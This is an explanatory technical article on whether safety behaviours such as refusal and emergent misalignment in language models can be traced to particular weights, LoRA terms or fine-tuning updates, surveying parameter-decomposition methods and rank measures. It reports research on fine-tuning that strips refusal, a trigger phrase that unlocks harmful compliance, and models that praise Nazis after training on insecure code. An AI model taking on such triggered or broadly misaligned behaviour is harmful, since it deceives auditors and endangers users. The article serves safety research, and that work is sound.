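# How weights, fine-tuning updates and behaviours correspond in language model safety

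## What would it mean for a behaviour to correspond to weights or to an update?

A language model uses billions of stored numbers, called weights, to compute a probability for each possible next piece of text. Training sets these weights, and fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific set of data, changes them. Some of a model's behaviours bear on safety, such as whether it refuses to help with a crime. Research on these behaviours often assumes that a behaviour depends on certain weights, or on part of the change that fine-tuning made, and that someone can identify which ones or which part. Such a claim is called a localisation. Whether a localisation holds is an empirical question.

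### Weights, activations and updates

Most weights are in matrices. A weight matrix W turns one vector of numbers, x, into another, Wx. Most current language models are transformers, which arrange their matrices in layers. For each piece of text, a vector called the residual stream passes through the layers in order. Each layer uses its own matrices to compute a new vector from the stream, then adds that vector to the stream. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the open model used in Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), has 48 layers and a residual stream of 5,120 numbers.

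Activations are the vectors a model computes between its input and its output. They change with the input, while the weights stay the same. Much of the evidence about where behaviours are located in a model concerns activations, and it does not automatically apply to weights.

An update, ΔW, is the difference between the weights after a stage of training and the weights before it. In supervised fine-tuning the data are prompts with target answers. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the procedure as a search for the update itself:

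minimise over Δθ: Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, sᵢ for the standing instructions in example i, uᵢ for the user's message and aᵢ for the target answer. Training adjusts θ to make the target answers as probable as possible. The formula doesn't specify which weights should change or how the model should respond to prompts outside the data.

Preference training and reinforcement learning also produce a weight update, ΔW. Preference training uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

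Many developers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead of training the full matrices. LoRA freezes W and learns an update ΔW = BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. The inner dimension shared by B and A caps the update's rank, which is the number of independent directions it can span. For a residual stream of width 5,120, a square matrix has about 26 million weights, while a rank-16 LoRA adapter for that matrix has 163,840, or 0.6% as many.

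An update can be small in its rank or in the number of weights it changes. A LoRA update has low rank but may change every entry of the matrix. Reinforcement learning tends to do the reverse. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) examined ten models and seven algorithms, including the preference method DPO, and found that training changed only 5–30% of the weights. The changes were spread across nearly all matrices and had nearly full rank. Supervised fine-tuning changes far more weights. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it leaves about 5–15% of weights unchanged, within a tolerance, compared with 70–95% for reinforcement learning.

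### Two failures after fine-tuning

Chat models refuse harmful requests because their developers trained them to. Qi and colleagues tested how well this training survives further fine-tuning. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions, had GPT-4 grade the responses from 1 to 5, and measured the share that received the worst grade. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten explicitly harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and made it comply with nearly any harmful instruction. One pass over Alpaca, a harmless, general collection of instructions and answers, also raised the share of worst-graded responses, from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat.

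Those models date from 2023, but the effect persists. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that fine-tuning aligned models on 100 benign examples raised their rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests from almost zero to as much as 85.7%, the worst case across their settings. They also found that starting answers with a fixed refusal-style opening cut the rate of unsafe answers by 50% without changing the weights. The fine-tuned models had therefore probably kept much of what they need to refuse.

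Benign fine-tuning often erodes refusal, but the size of the loss varies a good deal. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained a small Llama model on its own answers to the usual questions and saw far less harm than with human-written answers, which suggests that the harm comes from the content of the data rather than the mechanics of training. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four small open models on tasks with checkable answers. Harmfulness generally rose in the first pass or two through the data and then fell, and both 8-billion-parameter models ended about where they had started. Yet *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety loss in one of those two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, after ordinary LoRA training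 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that Vishnubhotla and colleagues also used. Some of the disagreement may come from the grading. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models trained on multiple-choice questions answered harmful requests with a single letter, and that an automatic grader marked many of these empty replies as unsafe.

Jan Betley and colleagues described the other failure in 2025, in work that *Nature* published in 2026. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant writes insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. Afterwards the models praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. This effect, in which narrowly bad data produce broadly bad behaviour, is called emergent misalignment. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and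 an answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Misalignment rates are hard to interpret without knowing the question set, since Nadaf reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on 8 selected questions but in 6% on 48 preregistered questions.

The experiment had two controls. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, the educational control, the assistant gave the same insecure code as in the original data, but the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security course. Neither control produced broad misalignment. The insecure code alone therefore cannot explain the effect, and Betley and colleagues attribute the difference to the malicious intent that the original data imply. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that the educational models still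 write insecure code about as often as the models trained on the original data. A model can thus learn the narrow behaviour that the data directly teach without the broad change in its behaviour on unrelated prompts.

The contrast with the educational control is weaker than it first appeared. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues repeated the control in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), using prompts that resembled the educational training data. GPT-4.1 then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with near zero on the standard prompts, while GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time. In Nadaf's 14-billion-parameter model, the contrast disappeared from the judged answers, of which 1.8–5.2% were misaligned after training on insecure code and 4.5–8.0% after training on the educational version. The evidence for the broader phenomenon is stronger than the evidence for this contrast. OpenAI's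 *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes it after training on wrong answers in many other fields and after reinforcement learning.

### Units, and how they might match

To ask whether such a behaviour corresponds to weights, we have to divide both the behaviour and the weights into units. A unit of weights may be a single number, a neuron, a layer or a direction that spans many entries. An update can also be divided, for instance, by layer, by strength of direction, or by the training examples that contributed to it.

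Behaviour also has to be divided, and how it divides depends largely on the choice of prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. On the standard questions, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. When it was instructed to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%. Anyone looking for the weights behind "misalignment" in that model would first have to decide whether the trigger, here the Python format, is part of the behaviour.

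Weights and behaviours could correspond in several ways. One part of the weights may carry one behaviour and nothing else, which a safety engineer would like best. One part may carry many behaviours, so that nobody can change refusal there without also changing, for example, fluency. Many parts may each carry the same behaviour. Or every behaviour may depend on all the weights together, so a claim to have localised a behaviour is informative only if it identifies something smaller than the whole.

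### The tests of a match

Suppose someone claims that refusal depends on a part P of the weights. Removing P, by setting it to zero or to its value before fine-tuning, should abolish refusal, which would show that P is necessary. Adding P to a model that lacks it should produce refusal, which would show that P is sufficient. The match is specific if other behaviours don't change. As a control, removing a random part of the same size should have much less effect. Otherwise, the model may refuse less only because it is damaged.

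A toy network illustrates why necessity and sufficiency need separate tests. Let x be 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. Two weights pass x on to a refusal score with a ceiling of 1:

r = min(1, w₁x + w₂x)

The network refuses when r exceeds one half. The table gives its response to a harmful request.

| w₁ | w₂ | Score r | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | refuses |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | refuses |
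| 1 | 0 | 1 | refuses |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | complies |

Someone who deletes one weight at a time sees no change, even in the score, and may conclude that neither weight affects refusal. Starting from the bottom row and restoring one weight gives the opposite impression, because either weight brings refusal back in full. Only deleting both shows that refusal depends on the pair. The same holds for updates. If fine-tuning had moved both weights from 0 to 1, undoing half of ΔW by resetting one weight to 0 would leave the new behaviour intact. Counting each weight separately makes the correspondence with refusal many-to-one, while counting the pair as a single unit makes it one-to-one.

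Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to the counterfactual definition of a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. If two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it, then by that definition neither rock caused it to break. Mueller advises running the experiment in both directions, deleting a component where it is active and injecting it where it is not. The argument is about neurons and attention heads, but it applies to any part one can delete.

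It is uncertain how often real models behave like the toy. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous, fully redundant causes in a large language model, and that contributions more often add up. Without its ceiling, the toy's contributions would add up too. Deleting one weight would lower r from 2 to 1, and although the network would still refuse, the drop in r would reveal the weight's contribution. This is a good reason to record a continuous score as well as the count of refusals. Real models do have backup components, which take over when another component fails. A search can find them by deleting the first component and then looking again.

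Nadaf's experiment shows how a match can pass some of these tests and fail others. He took a few directions in the residual stream along which the model's activations for the same text differ depending on whether it reads the text as the words of a reckless or a cautious speaker. He then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while blocking those directions in the activations. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to 0.0%, whereas blocking the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers, while a random vector of equal length produced none. The directions therefore pass the tests of necessity and sufficiency, each against a control. They appear to fail the test of specificity, because blocking them also removed the narrow behaviour that the data taught. However, Nadaf cautions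 that he measured that behaviour on the same alignment scale, so its disappearance is not separate evidence.

He also blocked the same directions in the weight gradient, which determines how training changes each weight. This had no effect (26.6% against 26.7%). The two experiments trained different sets of matrices and used only one model, so the contrast needs to be replicated. So far, the behaviour corresponds to directions in the activations, but the obvious way of carrying that correspondence over to the weights has failed.

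Lastly, a match should be stable. It should recur in other models, with other random seeds (the starting numbers that fix the chance elements of training), and when the same weights are rewritten in an equivalent form that leaves every output unchanged. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model on the same data with the same settings, and it complied with 73% or 82% of unsafe requests depending on the seed. An intervention that shifts refusal by five points in a single run is hard to distinguish from such noise. The location of updates seems more stable. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the weights changed by reinforcement learning overlap well beyond chance across seeds, and even across data and algorithms. That finding does not establish whether the overlapping weights carry any particular behaviour.

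### What depends on the answer

An auditor of a fine-tuned model wants to know what behaviours the fine-tuning added, but testing with prompts may not reveal them. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only if they ended in three nonsense words. The model gave harmful answers to 4.2% of plain requests and 63.3% of requests with the words added. An auditor could detect such a behaviour without guessing the words by inspecting the weight update ΔW, if the behaviour produces a recognisable pattern in it.

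Developers who want safeguards to survive fine-tuning make a similar assumption. SafeLoRA, one of the methods that Vishnubhotla and colleagues test, treats the weight difference between an aligned model and its unaligned version as the region of safety, and projects new updates onto it when they stray too far. *RefusalGuard* tries to preserve the internal structure on which refusal depends. Both assume that an update can be useful without changing whatever safety depends on. Pruning, which deletes weights, relies on the same assumption.

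Another way to remove a bad behaviour is to train the model further, which requires no localisation. OpenAI brought a GPT-4o model with emergent misalignment back to 0% misaligned answers with 120 examples of secure code. But when Dubiński and colleagues trained similar models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, the behaviour did not disappear entirely. The models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 0.41% of their answers to prompts that resembled the original code data were still misaligned, ten times the rate on the standard questions. An edit to the weights could in principle do better if it changed everything the behaviour depends on, including redundant parts.

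## Into what units can a model's weights be divided?

Before removing or transplanting part of a model's weights, researchers have to decide what counts as a part. Some divisions come with the architecture, such as the rows or individual entries of a matrix, and researchers can list them without running the model. Others depend on the numbers in the matrix or on how the model uses those numbers, so researchers have to compute or learn these divisions.

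### From single weights to singular directions

The smallest candidate is the single weight, the unit that many pruning methods score. Localising a behaviour to single weights assumes that it depends on a few entries, but even a very simple computation can involve every entry of a matrix. For example, the matrix uvᵀ adds the direction u to the residual stream whenever its input points along v. Its entry in row i and column j is uᵢvⱼ. Although the matrix has rank one, all 589,824 of its entries are nonzero for a stream of width 768, unless u or v contains zeros. If a weight matrix also computes other things, the same entries contribute to those too.

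Neurons are larger units. A transformer has blocks called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) between its attention layers. An MLP multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. Each number between the two matrices is a neuron, and its weights are one row of the first matrix and one column of the second. Many neurons have several functions, although dividing the weights this way assumes that each has one. The same neuron may respond to unrelated kinds of text. One reason is superposition, in which a network computes more things than it has neurons, so computations share neurons. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) mentions a construction that fits 64 separate circuits into layers 21 neurons wide. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues,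 2025) points out that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is still perfectly accurate, but it is longer than necessary and its parts don't match the network's functions.

Attention layers move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Each layer divides its matrices among several heads, and each head has its own pattern of which positions it draws on. Heads make good units if each pattern serves a separate function. In a four-layer model with six heads per layer, Bushnaq and colleagues found a head in the second layer that put most of its attention on the preceding token (a short piece of text). Other heads contributed to the same behaviour. The query and key matrices together set the attention pattern, and removing one learned piece of the query matrix, which was spread across the heads, sharply reduced attention to recent tokens. Removing most other pieces changed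 little. Deleting only the second-layer head would probably have left part of the behaviour in place.

Whole layers are safer units but less informative ones. Given "< u , v", the same model predicts a closing angle bracket with probability 0.547. Removing the relevant attention pieces in the second layer cut this to 0.015, and removing those in the third layer cut it to 0.02. Both layers are necessary, so the prediction can't be located in either one alone. Without the third-layer pieces, the model still predicted a bracket of some kind but shifted probability to round and square ones, so knowing which layer is involved gives little information about what it contributes.

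Singular directions avoid the problem with uvᵀ, because singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of such terms, each with a strength. But SVD makes the directions perpendicular, and it doesn't account for which inputs occur or what later layers do with the result. Suppose one mechanism writes to output 1 when the input points along (1, 0), and another writes to output 2 when it points along (0.6, 0.8). The rows of the matrix are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). SVD gives two directions, with strengths of about 1.26 and 0.63, and each mixes the two outputs equally. Deleting the weaker one damages both mechanisms, because it leaves two identical rows, (0.8, 0.4).

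There is a little evidence that this matters in trained networks. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, trained a two-layer attention model to find an earlier marker in a sequence and copy the token after it. A learned decomposition needed fewer pieces to match the model's outputs than a low-rank approximation built from singular directions did.

### Different weights, the same function

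A model's behaviour doesn't determine its units, because different weights can compute the same function. Take a network with two inputs, two neurons and one output. Each neuron applies ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0:

y = 2·ReLU(3x₁ − x₂) + 4·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂)

We can swap the two neurons, moving each one's input and output weights together. Or we can double the first neuron's input weights and halve its output weight:

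y = 1·ReLU(6x₁ − 2x₂) + 4·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂)

| Network | Inputs to neuron 1 | Inputs to neuron 2 | Output weights | y at (1, 2) | y at (0, 1) | Distance from original weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, −1 | 1, 2 | 2, 4 | 22 | 8 | 0 |
| Neurons swapped | 1, 2 | 3, −1 | 4, 2 | 22 | 8 | 5.83 |
| Neuron 1 rescaled | 6, −2 | 1, 2 | 1, 4 | 22 | 8 | 3.32 |

The three networks agree on every input, not only on these two. The order of terms in a sum doesn't matter, and ReLU(2z) = 2·ReLU(z), so halving the output weight cancels the doubling. The distance in the last column is the square root of the summed squared differences between the six weights. The original weights have length 5.92 by the same measure, so the swap moves them by 99% of that length without changing the network's outputs.

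Rescaling also shows why a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. In the original network, the largest weight is the 4 on the output of neuron 2. After rescaling, the largest is the 6 on an input to neuron 1, although both neurons contribute exactly what they did before.

Real transformers allow similar changes. Neurons can be swapped whatever the nonlinear function, so an MLP's 3,072 neurons can be in any order. Exact rescaling needs ReLU or a similar function, so it isn't possible in Bushnaq and colleagues' four-layer model, which uses a smoother one. Attention heads allow a wider range of changes. A head multiplies its input by a value matrix V and later multiplies the result by an output matrix O. For any invertible matrix M, replacing V with MV and O with OM⁻¹ leaves the product OV unchanged but can mix all the head's internal coordinates. Anyone who compares the weights of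 two separately trained models has to account for all these possible changes.

### Learning the pieces

Fixing the weights removes that ambiguity but leaves another, because a matrix can be written as a sum of other matrices in infinitely many ways. Parameter decomposition methods choose among these sums by what the pieces do. Braun and colleagues set three requirements. The pieces should add up to the original weights, the model should need few of them on any one input, and each should be simple, meaning that it spans few matrices and has low rank in each.

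One example is a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may be scattered over many neurons and layers, but together they form one direction in the space of all weights. Changing the weights along that direction changes the output on inputs that use the fact, while removing that whole component of the weights should have no effect on other inputs.

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the method they built on this idea, trains a set of pieces P₁, P₂ and so on, each as large as the whole network. A training step goes as follows:

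1. Run the original network, with weights θ, on an input x, and use gradients to estimate how much each piece affects the output.
2. Add up the k pieces with the largest estimates and run the network again with only that sum, κ, as its weights.
3. Adjust the pieces to lower three losses:
   - faithfulness: the mean squared difference between θ and ΣPᵢ
   - minimality: D(f(x; θ), f(x; κ)), the difference between the two outputs
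   - simplicity: Σ|λ|ᵖ over the singular values λ of the active pieces, with p between 0 and 1, which pushes each piece towards low rank

APD recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, including one that computes more functions than it has neurons. It would be hard to scale much further. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) note in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that every piece takes up as much memory as the whole network, that the method works only within a narrow range of settings, and that gradients often give a wrong estimate of how much a piece matters. The user also has to choose k in advance, though nobody knows how many mechanisms a real model uses at once.

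Their replacement, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), makes each piece a rank-one matrix inside a single weight matrix, so that W ≈ Σuᵢvᵢᵀ. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which lets them share neurons. Small auxiliary networks predict each piece's causal importance gᵢ(x), a number between 0 and 1. The lower it is, the more of the piece one can remove on input x without changing the output. Training then multiplies each piece by a random number:

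mᵢ = gᵢ(x) + (1 − gᵢ(x))·rᵢ, with rᵢ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1

A piece with importance 1 stays at full strength, while a piece with importance 0 can take any strength from zero to full. SPD has four losses. The first is the squared difference between W and the sum of the pieces. The second compares the randomly weakened model's output with the original's, and the third does the same with only one layer weakened at a time. The fourth, Σ|gᵢ(x)|ᵖ, penalises importance. Without it, the auxiliary networks could mark every piece as important.

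After SPD passed its tests on toy networks, Christensen and Smith tried it on GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. They decomposed the model on just two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and the other about Tiger Woods and golf. Suppressing one or two rank-one pieces in the first MLP made the model much less likely to predict the right sport for the athlete. The model still named Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete, so the edit affected only the association from athlete to sport.

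However, a handful of inputs produces activations in only a few directions, and nothing constrains how the pieces act in the others. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) tried this kind of decomposition on a 12-layer model with two prompts. The pieces reproduced the right answers on those prompts, but removing any of them had large side effects on other text.

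### Removing the worst combination of pieces

Random weakening rarely finds the combination of pieces whose removal does the most damage. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in 2026, searches for that combination. Gradient ascent sets the strengths of the supposedly unimportant pieces to make the output as wrong as possible, and training then adjusts the pieces to withstand this. The aim is for any set of pieces that includes the important ones to give the right output. If two pieces cancel each other, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the output, so both count as important.

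This stricter requirement rules out decompositions that are only lookup tables. Such a decomposition would have a separate piece for each training example, which produces the right output for that example alone, and a remainder that makes all the pieces sum to the original weights. Only one piece would be active at a time, but we would learn nothing from the pieces about how the network works. Switching on a few of the "unimportant" pieces would ruin the output, so the adversarial loss penalises this decomposition.

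The full loss has five terms:

L = β₁·adversarial + β₂·stochastic + β₃·importance + β₄·frequency + β₅·remainder

The adversarial and stochastic terms measure the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, from the original output to the output under worst-case and random weakening, respectively. The importance term is the same penalty as in SPD. The frequency term multiplies each piece's penalty by log₂(1 + its total importance across the batch), so a piece that is active more often gets a larger penalty each time it is active. This discourages solutions that combine two unrelated mechanisms in one rank-one piece. The remainder term is the squared size of W − Σuᵢvᵢᵀ, the part of the weights that the pieces don't cover.

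Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to their four-layer model, which has 67 million parameters and was trained on the Pile, a large text dataset. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 stayed in use. Each token needed an average of 205 of these, or 2.1%.

One of their examples shows what the adversarial search adds. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of pieces that still predicts "her" with all the others switched off, and found six, which raised the probability to 0.895. But when an adversary could set the strengths of the other pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six pieces promote "her" without suppressing the pathways that favour other words. When the search included adversarial weakening, the set grew to 150. A localisation tested only by switching everything else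 off may be similarly incomplete.

The decomposition is far from exact. The original model's prediction loss is 2.71, and with all the pieces at full strength it is 2.72. Keeping only the pieces that count as important on each token raises the loss to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model reached after 8–12% of its training compute. The decomposition is also not very robust to a longer adversarial search. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320, so some combinations of "unimportant" pieces still badly disrupt the output. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much more robustness is achievable, but they doubt that complete robustness is desirable, since it could rule out short descriptions that are accurate in almost every case.

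The evidence on stability is also mixed. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces even when the number available ranged from half to four times the baseline, which suggests that the count reflects something in the model. But Vigouroux and Sharkey report that the pieces from two decompositions of the same model, run with different random seeds, matched only partly. The average best cosine similarity was 0.48 for output directions and 0.51 for input directions, where 1 would mean identical.

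Pieces of a model's weights are more useful if someone can edit them. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the output direction of a single piece so that the model completed emoticons as surprised faces. A LoRA adapter trained on 947 examples produced the same behaviour with fewer side effects, even though the researchers had picked the task because it suited their own method.

Vigouroux and Sharkey had better results with a variant that takes less compute. It decomposes only the parts of each matrix that a chosen set of inputs uses and leaves the rest as a single piece. Training also includes ordinary text, which prevents the side effects described above. In the four-layer model, they extracted 1,638 pieces that handle CSS, the code that styles web pages, using about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition. When run alone, these pieces predicted CSS much as the original model does (a KL divergence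 of about 0.6) but failed on every other language tested (a divergence of 2 or more).

Vigouroux and Sharkey then studied a 12-layer model that completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Removing the pieces specific to either prompt erased the model's completion of that prompt and barely changed its output on other text. Swapping output directions between matched pieces made the model give each library the other's abbreviation. Weights and behaviour match almost one to one in this example, though they acknowledge that short memorised strings are an easy case.

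### Using activations to narrow the choice

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that a matrix can be decomposed in many ways and that the weights alone don't show which decomposition corresponds to anything the model does. Activations supply the missing constraint, because they show what information is present when the model uses a piece of the matrix. VPD also learns from the model's behaviour on text, but most of its training signal comes from the final output, which may be many layers away from the matrix.

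Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), learns two things together. An encoder describes each residual-stream activation r as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Each feature also acts as a switch gᵢ for one rank-one piece of the matrix, which is on when the feature is active and off otherwise. For an input x, the active pieces have to reproduce the matrix's own output:

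Wx ≈ Σ gᵢ·(vᵢᵀx)·uᵢ

Training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus the squared error of rebuilding r from its features, with an average of 32 features active per token.

Cao and colleagues tested ASPD on Qwen-3-8B, a model more than a hundred times the size of the one that VPD decomposed, but they split only one of its matrices, the attention output matrix of layer 17, into 36,864 pieces. To check whether the pieces are interpretable, they showed a judge model four texts that activate a piece and one that doesn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It was right 57% of the time for ASPD's pieces and 22% for VPD's, compared with 20% for guessing. They also removed the pieces with the strongest estimated effect on a chosen feature. This edit was 6.7 times as selective as removing random pieces, while the same procedure with VPD's pieces was no better than random.

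These results support the method more clearly than the argument behind it. Cao and colleagues also tested a simpler variant that skips rebuilding the activations. Its pieces were about as interpretable on Qwen (60%), although edits with them were less selective (2.5 times random). Some of the method's advantage over VPD must therefore come from something other than rebuilding the activations. Cao and colleagues ran the VPD comparison themselves, but VPD still did worse under more lenient scoring.

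Activation features aren't unique either. Bushnaq and colleagues found that in transcoders, a related kind of feature dictionary, the number of features in use grows roughly in line with the size of the dictionary, because broad features split into narrow ones. ASPD ties each piece to a feature, so it may have the same problem. It also drops the requirement that the pieces sum to W. The pieces are useful for describing what the matrix does to ordinary text, but subtracting one from W doesn't necessarily remove something that was there.

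### What this has shown about safety behaviours

None of these papers has yet directly tested safety behaviours such as refusal, compliance with harmful requests or emergent misalignment. Their examples are pronouns, brackets, emoticons, web code, athletes and memorised import lines. Most of the models are also unsuitable for such tests, since GPT-2 small and the models trained on the Pile were never trained to refuse. Qwen-3-8B is more realistic, but only one of its matrices was studied, which is too little to test whether a behaviour depends on a few pieces of the whole model.

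Redundancy would complicate such a test. In the two-weight refusal network of the previous section, a decomposition that keeps as few pieces as possible would mark only one weight as important. Adversarial removal wouldn't expose the mistake, because it can only weaken the unmarked weight. Vigouroux and Sharkey raise this concern about parameter decomposition in general and suspect it may be more serious for their own variant, where the catch-all piece can absorb a spare mechanism.

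It may be more practical to study only what training changes. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest applying VPD only to the difference that fine-tuning makes, or describing each training step as a mixture of strengthening, weakening and altering existing pieces and adding new ones. Cao and colleagues propose using ASPD to compare a fine-tuned model's mechanisms with its base model's. Both groups leave this to future work.

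## Into what units can a fine-tuning update be divided?

The update ΔW to a weight matrix is itself a matrix, so researchers can divide it by entry, layer or singular direction, as they do the weights. If it came from a LoRA adapter, they can also divide it into the adapter's terms. Dividing it by the training steps or examples that produced it requires records of the training as well as ΔW.

An update is in one way easier to study than a whole model. Models trained separately may have their neurons in different orders, but a fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights and normally keeps their arrangement, so we can compare the two entry by entry. This comparison requires the right parent. In a single-author preprint, *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) found that the released supervised version of OLMo 2 1B doesn't descend from the main release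 of its base model. Its weights had a cosine similarity of 0.00 with that release and 0.995 with its real parent, a checkpoint from late in pretraining. Subtracting the wrong parent still gave a matrix that looked like an ordinary update on the measures described below.

### The terms of an adapter

A LoRA update BA of rank r is a sum of r terms, b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + bᵣaᵣ, where each b is a column of B and each a is a row of A. Each term responds to one input direction and adds one output direction, so the terms look like natural units. But they aren't unique. For any invertible r × r matrix M,

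BA = (BM)(M⁻¹A)

The product stays the same while the columns and rows change. With rank two, for instance, one choice of M gives

b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ = b₁(a₁ − a₂) + (b₁ + b₂)a₂

The two sides are the same update, so the model behaves identically with either. Take an input x for which a₁x and a₂x both equal 1, so that the full update adds b₁ + b₂ to the output. Deleting the second term on the left leaves b₁, while deleting the second term on the right leaves zero, because (a₁ − a₂)x is zero. An experimenter who deletes "term 2" and then measures refusal could therefore get different results from the same adapter, depending on how the update is written. Training stops at a particular B and A, but the model's outputs are no reason to prefer that pair to any other with the same product.

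A rank-one adapter avoids the problem, because M is then a single number that only rescales the adapter's one term. This makes rank-one adapters attractive for training a separate adapter for each behaviour. For higher ranks, singular value decomposition of the product BA gives terms that don't depend on M. These terms are unique, apart from paired sign changes, if their strengths all differ. However, they can mix separate mechanisms, as in the two-mechanism example in the previous section.

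### How many directions does an update use?

If an update used only a few directions, someone could test them one at a time. There are several ways to count the directions an update uses. Let σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … be the strengths of the singular directions. Direction i has a share qᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ of the total strength and a share pᵢ = σᵢ²/Σσⱼ² of the total squared strength, or energy. The table shows five of these counts for a matrix with strengths 3, 1, 1 and 1.

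| Measure | Definition | Value for 3, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | number of σᵢ that are at least 1% of σ₁ | 4 |
| Entropy effective rank | exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ) | 3.46 |
| Energy rank | fewest directions that hold 90% of the energy | 3 |
| Participation ratio | 1/Σpᵢ² | 1.71 |
| Stable rank | Σσᵢ²/σ₁², which equals 1/p₁ | 1.33 |

The squared strengths are 9, 1, 1 and 1, so the first direction holds 9/12, or 75%, of the energy. The stable rank is 12/9, or about 1.33, and the participation ratio is 1/(0.75² + 3 × 0.083²), or about 1.71. Four equal strengths would score 4 on every measure. The matrix is diffuse by the threshold count and concentrated by the stable rank, and both descriptions are accurate because it has four directions, one of which dominates.

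Real updates look much the same. Altaf fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, and compared each update with noise, which he got by subtracting one random initialisation of the model from another. Even noise has unequal singular values, and theory predicts a stable rank of about 224, a quarter of the maximum, for a random 896 × 896 matrix. A raw stable rank is therefore hard to interpret without the value for noise of the same shape. The next table gives some of his results for the Qwen model, as percentages of the maximum rank.

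| Matrix | Threshold count | Entropy effective rank | Participation ratio | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update from instruction data | 97.3 | 81.6 | 38.1 | 9.7 |
| Update from Wikipedia text | 97.2 | 81.0 | 36.5 | 9.3 |
| Update from Python code | 97.5 | 81.7 | 37.4 | 9.4 |
| Update from scrambled text | 94.1 | 74.5 | 20.2 | 4.2 |
| Update from preference training (DPO) | 96.6 | 81.0 | 29.5 | 5.3 |
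| Same, with half the preferences swapped | 96.7 | 81.1 | 30.4 | 5.5 |
| Original weights | 97.6 | 84.6 | 53.7 | 17.8 |
| Noise | 99.6 | 92.8 | 75.4 | 43.6 |

The instruction update has only 2% fewer directions than noise when the count includes every direction with at least 1% of the strongest direction's strength, but its stable rank is 4.5 times lower. Its top direction holds 4.2% of the energy, compared with 0.6% for noise, and many weak directions hold most of the rest. The 1% threshold is also arbitrary, and raising it to 10% puts the update's count 18% below that of noise.

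Altaf found the same pattern in thirteen pairs of released models with up to 8 billion parameters, where the update's stable rank was 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise. But this concentration doesn't show that an update contains anything special, because the original weights are also more concentrated than noise, and so is the difference between the two unrelated OLMo models, by a factor of 4.4.

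### Does the shape reflect the behaviour?

The better comparison is with training unrelated to alignment. Training the Qwen model on instruction data, Wikipedia or code produced updates of almost the same shape. In SmolLM2, the data affected the shape, but the instruction update fell between the Wikipedia and code updates.

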